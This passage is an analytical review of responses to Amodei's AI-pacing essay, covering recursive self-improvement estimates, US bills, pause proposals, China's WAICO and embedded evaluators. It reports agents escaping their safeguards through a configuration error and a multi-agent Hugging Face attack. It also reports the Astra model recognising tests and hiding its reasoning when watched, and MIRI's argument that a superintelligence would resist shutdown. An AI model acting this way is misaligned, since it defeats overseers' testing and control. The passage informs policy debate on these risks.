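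AI progress can speed up without becoming a runaway process. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) try to work out when it would become one in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. In their model, more capable AI makes research more productive, research makes algorithms more efficient, and more efficient algorithms produce more capable AI. They call the acceleration self-sustaining if this loop keeps speeding up progress even when staff, computing power and other outside inputs don't grow.

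The strength of the loop is the product of three elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. In simplified form, the condition is:

(return to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency) > 1

Cunningham and colleagues put the first term at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each been tripling every year. They put the third at about 6.5, using a scale based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI models. The middle term would therefore have to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. This means a model one point higher on the index, as Claude Opus 4.8 is compared with Opus 4.7, would have to make research about 15% more productive.

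So far the gain seems to be smaller. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. Studies from the start of that period found no clear productivity gain for engineers using AI, while Anthropic engineers more recently reported a fourfold gain. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% a point (ln 4 ÷ 16). Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated their gain, which would make the true figure lower.

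The 9% is an average, though, and they believe the return is rising. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the return over those last four would be about 17% a point, which is above the threshold. Nobody outside the companies has the data to rule this out. The threshold is also uncertain, because it depends partly on an estimate of algorithmic progress from 2024.

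Other evidence is mixed. In Anthropic's tests of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. But researchers may run short of computing power for experiments, and AI agents may soon use up the easy improvements. Cunningham and colleagues expect any acceleration to come first in narrow fields where a computer can check the answer, such as software and mathematics. Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, reports that Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, in late 2026. If the proof stands, it shows extraordinary ability in one of these fields, but it does not measure how much AI speeds up AI development.

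The public evidence therefore supports a weaker version of Amodei's premise, that progress at one leading company has become faster and that AI is probably an important reason. Nobody has shown that this acceleration sustains itself, but his claim does not require that. Spending on chips and staff is also growing, and AI's help on top of that can make progress much faster even if the acceleration is not self-sustaining.

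### The botnet forecast

Amodei's worry that a swarm of agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months is less well supported. Il Foglio objects that he does not explain how he arrived at it. The July agents were running with reduced safeguards and escaped through a configuration error, and their escape fell far short of a persistent botnet across the whole internet.

Deriving the forecast properly would require estimating how much more capable the agents would have to be and when they would reach that level. It would also require assessing whether developers would have corrected the behaviour by then, and whether defenders with similar models could stop the attack. Amodei assumes a similar level of misalignment and bases the timing on accelerating progress, so any doubt about the acceleration also applies to the forecast.

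It is too early to settle the matter, because the period, counted from his essay, runs from mid-March to mid-September 2027. Even if it passes without such a swarm, he could say that one was possible but nobody happened to release it, or that precautions worked.

### Acting before the evidence is complete

Supporters of pacing can accept most of these criticisms and still want to act now. If AI does start to speed up its own development, the clearest evidence will arrive when there is least time to use it. Lawmakers are slow, and The Straits Times expected Congress to act only after a disaster, such as an AI attack on a bank or critical infrastructure. Cunningham and colleagues, whose estimate is below the threshold, do not rule out crossing it in the near future, and they warn that sudden gains would leave less time to put safeguards in place. Mowshowitz writes in *AI #195* that superintelligent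 AI researchers might or might not arrive within a year if trends continue.

This is a good argument for preparing, but it doesn't establish how much to give up. Bessent could use the same reasoning to argue for moving fast, since a country that waits for proof that China is pulling away may also have waited too long. The choice depends on how much a country would lose by taking each precaution if the danger turned out not to be real.

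Some measures would be only a small burden. Companies could publish how quickly their algorithms are improving and what share of technical advances AI produces, as Cunningham and colleagues request, and evaluators could check those figures. Amodei's waiting period would also be a fairly small burden at today's pace. The evidence is good enough to justify measures like these, but it gives weaker support to his demand that every company slow down immediately, whatever the measurements show.

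Even a rule that rarely takes effect gives somebody power. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complains that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who would hold the kill switch. The danger that officials will misuse this power is real, but it exists even without a new law. The White House showed in June that it could already block a model using a law meant for something else. A statute that set out the grounds for such a decision and let companies appeal could leave officials with less arbitrary power than they have now.

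## The case for binding law or a full stop

Many critics share Amodei's worry but think his remedy is too weak. Some want governments to set the pace through laws with penalties, because they doubt that companies will restrain themselves once restraint becomes expensive. Others want companies to stop building more capable models until somebody shows that doing so is safe. Many hold both views, and the most drastic bill in Congress reflects both.

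### Promises that cost money

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but thinks his concern clearly comes second to business. Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf wrote in September that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public", and the shares began trading two months later. Karpf argues that every part of the plan benefits Anthropic and that the company can revise any part that gets in its way.

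Karpf replies that bank supervisors, Amodei's model for embedded evaluators, work inside banks only because the government requires it, and that their monitoring works because of the threat of huge fines. An evaluator invited by the company can write a critical report but cannot punish anyone. Karpf sees a closer parallel in Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. Without government enforcement, he expects the industry to capture its monitors, especially with so much money involved.

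Karpf goes too far when he says Amodei wants the public to trust the industry to regulate itself. Turan (2026) reported in *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models* that Amodei had already called for "more serious and binding regulation" in June, and Amodei's November essay rejects self-regulation as a complete solution. Both men now want a law, but they differ on how much influence the companies should have over it and how much to expect from voluntary measures until it passes.

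Amodei does not want to wait for a law because Congress can take several years to act, and he thinks AI could go from a toy to a "country of geniuses" in that time (quoted in Turan). This is a good reason to begin before a law passes, but it leaves open whether a company will keep a promise when doing so means losing customers to a rival.

Under its 2025 safety framework, OpenAI might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards (Rodriguez, 2026, *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*). In the summer of 2026, OpenAI did hold back its largest training run for several weeks to improve security and testing, after its Astra model proved extremely good at hacking. The delay was expensive, and it counts in Amodei's favour. But Rodriguez also reports that testers told OpenAI they could not tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released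 it anyway. A regulator with the power to block releases could have made that decision instead.

### Reports that nobody can act on

The worry thezvi raised about Amodei's outline, that companies could game their risk reports, is also about enforcement. He values the reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and sometimes Google publish, which have revealed embarrassing and alarming things about the companies. But those reports were useful because the companies wrote them in good faith. If a company wrote one in bad faith, a reader could at best notice, so an audit helps only if somebody can judge the report and stop the model.

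Amodei's November outline supplies the power to stop a model, but not the standard that the model would have to meet.

thezvi also doubts the theory behind Anthropic's voluntary steps, which Amodei calls the "Race to the Top". Amodei describes how it works in recruitment. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and after a few such messages those companies usually take more interest in the practice. He admits that this works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. thezvi likes the recruitment tactic but thinks that even Anthropic's standards are far too low, so the world gets a faster race in exchange for inadequate precautions. Since Amodei concedes that a company can exert this influence from behind, the theory is a weak reason for Anthropic to stay in front.

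The most damaging criticism concerns Anthropic's lobbying. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, agrees with many of the proposals in the November essay. But he says Anthropic had supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. That draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if it posed imminent catastrophic harm. Amodei's fifth principle would let an agency block a model at a much lower threshold. He has promised to make passing his five principles a top priority. Bullock suggests testing that promise by writing the strong bill the essay describes and asking Anthropic to say publicly whether it supports it.

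### The bills in Congress

Several bills would replace voluntary promises with legal duties, though they differ in how much a company must prove before going ahead.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. It mostly leaves the burden on the government. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), developers of the largest models would have to publish plans for managing severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside review. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) explains that a new under secretary of commerce could license the outside reviewers. The models themselves would not need a licence. The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use, but only after finding an "imminent catastrophic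 risk".

In an early reading of the bill in *AI #179 Part 2*, thezvi noted that it did not require developers to reduce catastrophic risk below any particular level. He also worried that enforcement would depend on one political appointee. If that official did not want to enforce the law, nobody else could, including the states whose laws the bill would displace.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, puts more of the burden on companies. The Department of Energy would test any model trained with more than 10^26 operations before it went on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, and those that refused to take part would face daily fines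 and could not release the model. But a test before sale would probably miss models that a company uses only internally.

The AI Kill Switch Act, sponsored by Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to maintain a way to shut down their systems in an emergency. The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to use it, and a company that ignored the order could be fined up to $20 million a day, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An 'AI Kill Switch'*. Karpf finds penalties of this kind missing from Amodei's plan. But a shutdown order would come only after someone had noticed the danger, which may be too late if agents have already copied themselves elsewhere.

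None of these bills had become law by early December, and any that have not passed will lapse when the new Congress meets in January. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote in December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 1 December Trahan was rewriting the bill, possibly without Obernolte, to add disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement and to leave stricter state laws in place.

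Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November and that 56% of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. That is a weaker mandate for safety law than it sounds, because the local ballot measures against data centres were mainly about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure, as Landes points out in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control*.

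Trump could also veto whatever passes. Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects a veto, while Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks Republicans may now be willing to cooperate (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). If every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Democrats will have at least 259 and 56, so they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. Trump's term runs until January 2029, so a binding law may well arrive after the period Amodei is most worried about. His argument about time therefore looks stronger after the election than it did in June.

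### Stopping until it is shown to be safe

The second group doubts that careful regulation would be enough even if Congress passed it tomorrow. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which also published the 2023 pause letter, released a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would stay until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who developed modern AI. Someone who does not think disaster is likely could still sign because they think the chance is too high to accept and that a few companies have no right to accept it for everyone else.

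The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) makes a stronger claim. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Training adjusts a model's parameters until its behaviour scores well, but nobody chooses or can fully inspect the goals that result. They reason that goals that produce good behaviour in training may produce very different behaviour once a system has more options. They compare this with evolution, which gave people a taste for sweet food because sugar supplied energy. People later invented calorie-free sweeteners, which satisfy the taste without supplying the energy.

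An AI system far more capable than people, with goals incompatible with human survival, would have reason to prevent anyone from switching it off and to take the resources people need to live. Researchers can test methods for preventing this only on systems too weak to take over. The methods must then work the first time they are used on a system that could take over, because there may be no second attempt.

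If that is right, slowing the race only delays the same outcome. An extra year or two would help only if researchers solved the problem in that time, and Yudkowsky and Soares think a solution is much further away. Capability thresholds don't solve the problem either, because somebody has to judge whether a model is safe enough to cross one. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, argue that nobody can yet judge this reliably. They fear that case-by-case approval would let companies continue dangerously "with a stamp of approval", as Common Dreams quotes them.

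The tests of Astra support part of this. Rodriguez reports that the model could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. Good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of safety if the model may be behaving well because it is being tested. But these results show only that two current methods are becoming less reliable. Better methods may still be possible, and Amodei wants the extra time partly to find them.

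Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, objects that Amodei's waiting periods are too short and that nothing he proposes would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. His objection to the waiting periods is fair, but he overlooks the capability thresholds, which could stop progress altogether if an agency set them strictly enough. An agency might not do that, though, with companies and the White House pressing it to be lenient.

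Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, according to Boston 25 News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Once the pause ended, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, and some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill. Landes reports that the pause would cover systems trained on more than 10^25 operations, which today's leading models far exceed, and that both versions of the bill are in committee.

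Its definition of superintelligence could extend the permanent ban to systems already on sale if meeting any one of the criteria is enough. Crowell & Moring say the criteria include the ability to accelerate AI research, to enter secured systems without authorisation, and to keep running when a person tries to shut the system down. Existing models arguably meet the first two.

Representative Ro Khanna, who co-sponsored that bill, also plans a narrower one that would ban models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards exist. When Amodei's first essay came out, Khanna said it "doesn't go nearly far enough", according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). Amodei now also opposes full self-improvement, but he would prevent it with a waiting period, while Khanna would ban the models that could do it.

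### A stop that bound everyone

People who argue about a stop often mean different things by it. *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a dialogue by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, makes fun of this. One speaker keeps proposing an agreement with China that each side could check and enforce, and the other keeps replying that America cannot pause alone. MIRI also wants an international agreement and has drafted a treaty.

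Some campaigners ask companies to stop regardless of what others do. Alexander, who supports a global pause, thinks this is a mistake. He argues that if no global pause happens, the best remaining hope is that the companies in the race take alignment seriously, and persuading those companies to leave would remove that hope. In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, thezvi replies that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue. Alexander's argument could be such a reason, but only for someone who thinks a careful company has a real chance of succeeding, and MIRI thinks it has almost none.

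Amodei's fear that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first is a serious objection to stopping alone. If everyone were bound to stop, the objection would become a doubt that the stop could be enforced. His second reason, the benefits of AI, would still apply to those that only better models could provide, though people have barely begun to explore what today's models can do.

That leaves Amodei's belief that people can build AI safely. He has promised to stop if he comes to believe otherwise, so Anthropic will continue unless the evidence turns against that belief. The 2025 statement would have everyone wait until the evidence supports it. While experts disagree, as they do now, the first rule lets development continue and the second does not. Amodei also calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well, which suggests that researchers could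 learn a great deal during a stop without building anything stronger. MIRI has less reason than other supporters of a stop to rely on this argument, because it doubts that lessons from weaker systems will hold for much stronger ones.

Amodei probably would not support a stop that every country joined and nobody could evade, since two of his three reasons against a pause would still apply, and thezvi presumes the same. If Amodei confirmed it, he would have to defend, without appealing to China, his confidence that AI can be built safely.

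## The case for including China from the start

A slowdown that leaves China out can last only as long as the American lead does. Chinese developers could also cause the kind of accident that the others were slowing down to avoid. Some critics, in China and elsewhere, conclude that Beijing should help write the rules from the beginning. They add that calling China an adversary now will make it harder to win its agreement later.

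### Beijing's reply and the newspapers' replies

On 14 September, two days after the essay appeared, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded briefly to a question about it. He said all parties should work together on AI and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). He criticised how Amodei treats China but left open whether AI development should slow down. A commentary in The Straits Times, *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, argued that Beijing wants an equal say in setting the standards.

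State newspapers were harsher. Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" in an editorial that accused Amodei of trying to hold back Chinese AI, preserve an American monopoly and shut China out of global governance. NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"* quotes the editorial at length. "Cold War playbook" is the newspaper's phrase, though Alberto credits it to Xi Jinping. China Daily compared the companies' proposed coordination to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list. It added that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global," as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*.

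The charge that the plan excludes China is only partly fair. Amodei wants an agreement with China and allows for a narrow one early. But China Daily has a point about who drafts the rules. If the democracies settle the tests, thresholds and waiting period in the second step, they will be asking China in the third to accept a text it had no part in writing.

The Global Times editorial also argues that cutting China off from global AI innovation would raise the risk of losing control of AI everywhere. Amodei has a similar worry, since he expects Chinese projects to run alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent. He concludes that the United States must stay ahead of those projects, while the newspaper thinks it should work with them. Some of that work needs no treaty. For example, an American developer that finds a training method makes models deceptive can publish the finding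 so that Chinese developers can avoid the method.

Xiao Qian, vice dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, thinks Amodei wants tighter restrictions partly to protect Anthropic, according to Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*. Chinese open-source models are challenging the company's closed ones on cost and performance. In the same article, Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, says that an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" once people believe its technology will decide the contest between nations, which raises its valuation and makes it harder for others to enter the market.

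American reporting supports the general suspicion, though not the specific claim about Amodei. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how Palantir and Scale AI urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China, then both won large government contracts. But Chinese companies also have a commercial interest in looser chip controls.

### An organisation based in Shanghai

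China had been promoting its own approach for more than a year. In July 2025 a conference in Shanghai released the Global AI Governance Action Plan, which calls AI "an international public good", according to Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) records that Premier Li Qiang told the same conference the world needed a global framework with broad consensus "as soon as possible". He also proposed an international body to keep AI from becoming "the preserve of a few countries and a few enterprises", the German broadcaster DW reported.

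Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, signed the agreement founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on 16 July 2026. The agreement sets up WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation in Shanghai to promote cooperation and keep AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). By 9 November, WAICO had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, according to a Foreign Ministry briefing reported in Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). Russia accepted the agreement by a decree that took effect on 26 November.

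Beijing says it wants the United Nations at the centre of AI governance, so it is slightly awkward that WAICO is not a UN body. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) that the organisation follows the purposes of the UN Charter. The Russian site Клерк.ру says in *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* that WAICO relies on the UN as its central platform. The UN's secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing and said the next day that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". But China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes WAICO as an attempt to shape governance outside the UN system.

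WAICO is not yet a place where the two leading AI powers could agree to slow down. Its first 29 signatories included no member of the G7 or the European Union, according to The Business Times' *Waico*. The Foreign Ministry says the organisation will focus on practical cooperation and on building AI skills and capacity in the Global South. The ministry's summary of the agreement mentions safety, but not limits on capability or inspection of developers.

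The members also have their own demands. At WAICO's first meeting, in Beijing in November, an Iranian official called for every country to have affordable, non-discriminatory access to computing power and models, and warned against technological restrictions, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. Many developing countries probably care more about access to AI than about slowing it down. Also in November, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, invited the United States to join (UA.News, *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*). If it did, some of its fellow members would be countries that want chips it refuses to let them buy.

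The United States has its own grouping, Pax Silica, to secure the AI supply chain. On 15 November it and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure. Mao Ning, another Foreign Ministry spokesperson, replied the next day that nobody should be "drawing lines along ideological differences or forming exclusive groupings", according to Tseng (2026), *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*, a report for The Epoch Times, a newspaper hostile to the Chinese government. The division isn't quite ideological, since the signatories include the monarchies of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The ten share a willingness to keep sensitive technology from "hostile actors", a phrase the declaration uses without naming China.

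### What China does about the same risks at home

Official statements suggest that China's government believes, at least to some extent, in the danger of losing control of AI. If it did not, inviting China to write rules on that danger would achieve little. InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) reports that Xi, in his speech at the July conference, called for greater awareness of the risks and for AI to stay under human control. An earlier Chinese statement in MIRI's collection calls for testing over the whole life of an AI system, so that people can "press the stop button at critical moments". MIRI wants an international halt and so has reason to look for encouraging signs, but the statement is clear enough.

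The concern also appears in technical documents. Tom's Hardware reports that China's national standards body and internet regulator say AI may go beyond human control and that its development needs monitoring. In September 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee had already published a framework describing how this might happen, with an AI system acquiring outside resources, copying itself and trying to take control from people. The framework is guidance, so a company that ignores it does not automatically break the law.

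Seventeen Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, also signed voluntary commitments through an industry alliance in December 2024. They promised to maintain safety teams and to test their models by attacking them, much as Western companies had promised at the Seoul AI summit that May.

Outsiders can check some Chinese developers' claims about their models more easily than they can check an American company's, because many of the leading Chinese models are open-weight. Researchers anywhere can download one and test it without asking permission. If a developer says its model refuses to help make biological weapons, they can test that claim and find out how easily a user could remove the refusal. But researchers can learn little from a downloaded model about how the company trained it, and nothing about a stronger model that the company has kept for its own use. This gap is serious because the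 Hugging Face attack came mostly from an unreleased model. Outside testing of open weights therefore cannot replace an evaluator inside the company.

The Chinese government may also mean something different by AI safety. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security. In September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an article that named six main risks from AI and put regime security first. He warned that hostile forces could use models outside China's control to spread messages that threaten "political security", according to Vesti.bg's *Двойният страх на Китай от изкуствения интелект*, which relays a Newsweek report. The other risks he named included attacks on critical infrastructure, foreign spying, export restrictions and the use of AI in war.

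Some of these fears would make an agreement harder. A government that worries about foreign models and foreign spies is unlikely to welcome foreign evaluators into its leading companies. But agents that hijack computers and attack power grids would alarm both governments, regardless of their views on free speech. Their concerns therefore overlap, but only narrowly. According to the same report, Beijing refuses to slow its race with American companies and plans to spread AI throughout Chinese society by 2035, so its concern about control has not yet led it to support pacing.

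### A lead in what?

Stefan Bauschard (2026), a Western critic of Amodei's approach to China, agrees in *The Race to What?* that the United States cannot stop developing AI while China continues, and that democracies need enough AI to defend themselves. But he doubts that anyone has explained what a "lead" is. One country might have the best model at mathematics while the other has put AI into more factories, vehicles and hospitals. He thinks a lead matters only if it changes what one side can do to the other. The United States would be at a grave disadvantage if China could attack its infrastructure with AI and it could neither stop the attack nor recover from it, but not if a Chinese model merely scored slightly better on a general test.

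An uneven American lead is a problem for Amodei's plan as well as his rhetoric, because the plan relies on the lead to determine how much American companies can slow down. If they are a year ahead of China in one field and level in another, the answer depends on which field is used, and he doesn't say how to choose.

Amodei gives one example of what China could do with a lead in AI, which is to dominate democracies militarily, for instance with AI-driven drones. Bauschard replies that drones also need minerals, factories, engineers and supply chains, none of which a better model provides. He is right that models are only part of military power, but this may support Amodei's argument. If China and the United States had equally good models, China, as the world's largest manufacturer, could probably build far more drones, which would be a reason for the United States to want better models.

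His more worrying argument is that a large American lead could provoke China, even if Washington sees it as a safety margin. He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of the magazine Foreign Policy. It warned that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to human-level general AI, they might move against Taiwan or sabotage the American effort before the advantage became permanent. Amodei wants to widen the lead over three to five years, which would leave plenty of time for such fears to grow.

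Nobody can say how likely China is to go to war to avoid losing the AI race. Its leaders would have to believe that AI will be decisive, that they are about to lose, and that a war would go better for them than coming second. But the danger grows with the size of the US lead and with Beijing's uncertainty about how the United States would use it. Early talks could reduce that uncertainty even if they did not change the lead, which is one of the better reasons to begin them before the democracies have settled everything among themselves.

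Bauschard also finds a contradiction in Amodei's essay. Amodei warns that AI may escape human control, but when he discusses China he assumes that AI will obey whichever government owns it. The two fears are compatible, since nobody knows in advance whether an advanced system will be obedient, but they call for different policies. Staying ahead of China makes sense if the main danger is an obedient AI in Chinese hands. If the main danger is an AI that obeys nobody, a Chinese accident is as bad as an American one, and what Chinese developers know about safety matters more than how far behind they are.

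### Whether hostile language costs cooperation

In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to The Straits Times, the freelance policy adviser Lorenzo Falcucci says it is unrealistic to call China a "grave danger" and then expect it at the negotiating table. He is at least as concerned about the audience at home, and cites a study which found that describing adversaries negatively makes the public more resistant to cooperating with them against a common threat. If that holds for AI, Amodei's second step could make his third harder, because voters who had accepted a slowdown as a way to beat China might punish a government that then made a deal with it.

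Falcucci doesn't name the study, so it is hard to say how large the effect was or whether it would last. He also notes that it measured public attitudes, not those of the leaders who make the decisions. The evidence is suggestive at best, but the mechanism is plausible, and politicians who need votes for a treaty would have to take it seriously.

The effect on Beijing is probably smaller. China's Foreign Ministry objected to November's supply chain declaration even though it did not name China. Chinese officials can see which chips they are not allowed to buy, and politer language would not change that. Falcucci accepts that the export controls may be sound, but he would open an offer of partnership with what both countries stand to lose instead of with the controls. Amodei would give up little by doing this, and the main benefit might be keeping Western voters open to an agreement.

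### Restricting chips and cooperating at the same time

Anthropic has sometimes described China in terms that leave little room for coordination. Tarun Chhabra (2025), who runs its national security policy, told the Senate that the Chinese Communist Party does not want coexistence with the United States and seeks "run-the-table dominance" in critical technologies. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a critique of the company's May paper in the ChinAI newsletter, argues that Anthropic treats such beliefs as doctrine and will not consider evidence against them. If Chhabra were right about everything China wants, coordination with China, the third step of Anthropic's plan, would have poor prospects whenever it was tried.

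A government can seek dominance and still want to avoid a disaster. The United States and the Soviet Union began the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, which Amodei mentions in his essay, in 1969 and signed their first agreements in 1972, while each was still trying to prevail over the other. Western countries kept restricting sales of advanced computers to the Soviet bloc throughout. So rivals can limit one kind of danger while competing over nearly everything else, and they can do it without lifting export controls.

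Restrictions and hostile essays evidently do not prevent talks. China and the United States announced a dialogue on AI in late September, less than two weeks after Guo's rebuke and while the chip controls were still in force.

The comparison is weaker on what the talks could achieve. By 1972 the Soviet Union had more land-based missiles than the United States, so a freeze did not lock it into second place. China is behind in AI, and Amodei wants it to fall further behind. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, quoted in the Los Angeles Times, asks what cooperation would look like if the United States wants China's help on safety while "restricting its access to frontier compute".

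The case for including China from the start is strongest for measures that would protect both China and the United States without much weakening either one's position. Examples are reporting dangerous incidents, stopping models from helping with biological weapons and testing models before release. China would not need American chips to do any of these, and the democracies would not need to go first.

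Limits on capability are harder to agree on, and much depends on their form. If both countries had to slow by the same proportion, China would stay behind for as long as the agreement lasted and would have little reason to sign. A fixed capability threshold would suit China better. American companies would probably reach it first and have to stop until their safeguards were good enough, while Chinese developers could keep catching up. Beijing might accept that, but Amodei might not, because American companies would lose the lead he wants to widen.

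## Whether evaluators inside a company can verify what it does

An agreement to slow down is worth little if one party can break it without the others noticing. Amodei's plan relies on embedded evaluators to observe what happens inside each developer. By the end of November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both agreed to let outside evaluators in, but on very different terms. How much an evaluator can verify depends mostly on those terms.

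### What an outside tester misses

Outside testers usually give a finished or nearly finished model questions and scenarios, then study its responses. These tests can show that the model is capable of something dangerous, but they are weaker evidence that it is safe. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, says it is very hard to know whether such results mean much outside the specific test settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, adds that results vary more when testers move from one model to many agents working together, as in the Hugging Face attack.

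Evaluators with inside access can also study models that the public has never seen. METR's November report on Anthropic, which came from a separate project, is an example. Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR drew on these models to estimate that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 times the earlier pace. Someone who looked only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed apart from one jump, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR also read a private version of the risk report that Anthropic had published in August, which allowed it to conclude, as no outsider could have, that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration"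 (Boston 25 News, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026).

Inside access also helps evaluators understand why a model behaves well in tests. With the training data and checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different stages of training), they can look for when a behaviour appeared and whether training rewarded it. This evidence may not settle the question, but it is not available from the finished model alone.

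The plan depends most on a third kind of evidence, about the company's own conduct. Evaluators might learn from access logs, internal documents and conversations with staff whether the company ignored an alarm from its monitoring system, or used a model for research during a promised waiting period. They cannot learn either of these things by testing the model.

For a review in 2025, Anthropic gave METR unredacted internal documents, written answers to questions and interviews with key employees. But an evaluator who depends on the company to supply documents may never learn of the ones it leaves out. Researchers investigating the Hugging Face attack, for example, expected to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call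 for independent reviews*. Evaluators who can search a company's systems themselves depend less on noticing such gaps.

### The conditions evaluators set

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published an open letter on what would make embedding evaluators in companies credible. The letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), later passed 200 signatures. Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

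The letter sets five conditions:

- **Independence.** No frontier developer should own or govern the evaluating organisation or have other significant business with it, and payment must not depend on the findings.
- **Variety.** Each company should admit several organisations with different expertise, and let them make their disagreements known.
- **Transparency.** Evaluators should disclose their methods, their findings and the limits on their access. They should be able to speak to the company's board without anyone filtering what they say. A company may redact material to protect things such as intellectual property and security, but only through a process with a time limit.
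- **Protection from retaliation.** An evaluator should not have to fear a lawsuit or the loss of its funding because of an unflattering conclusion.
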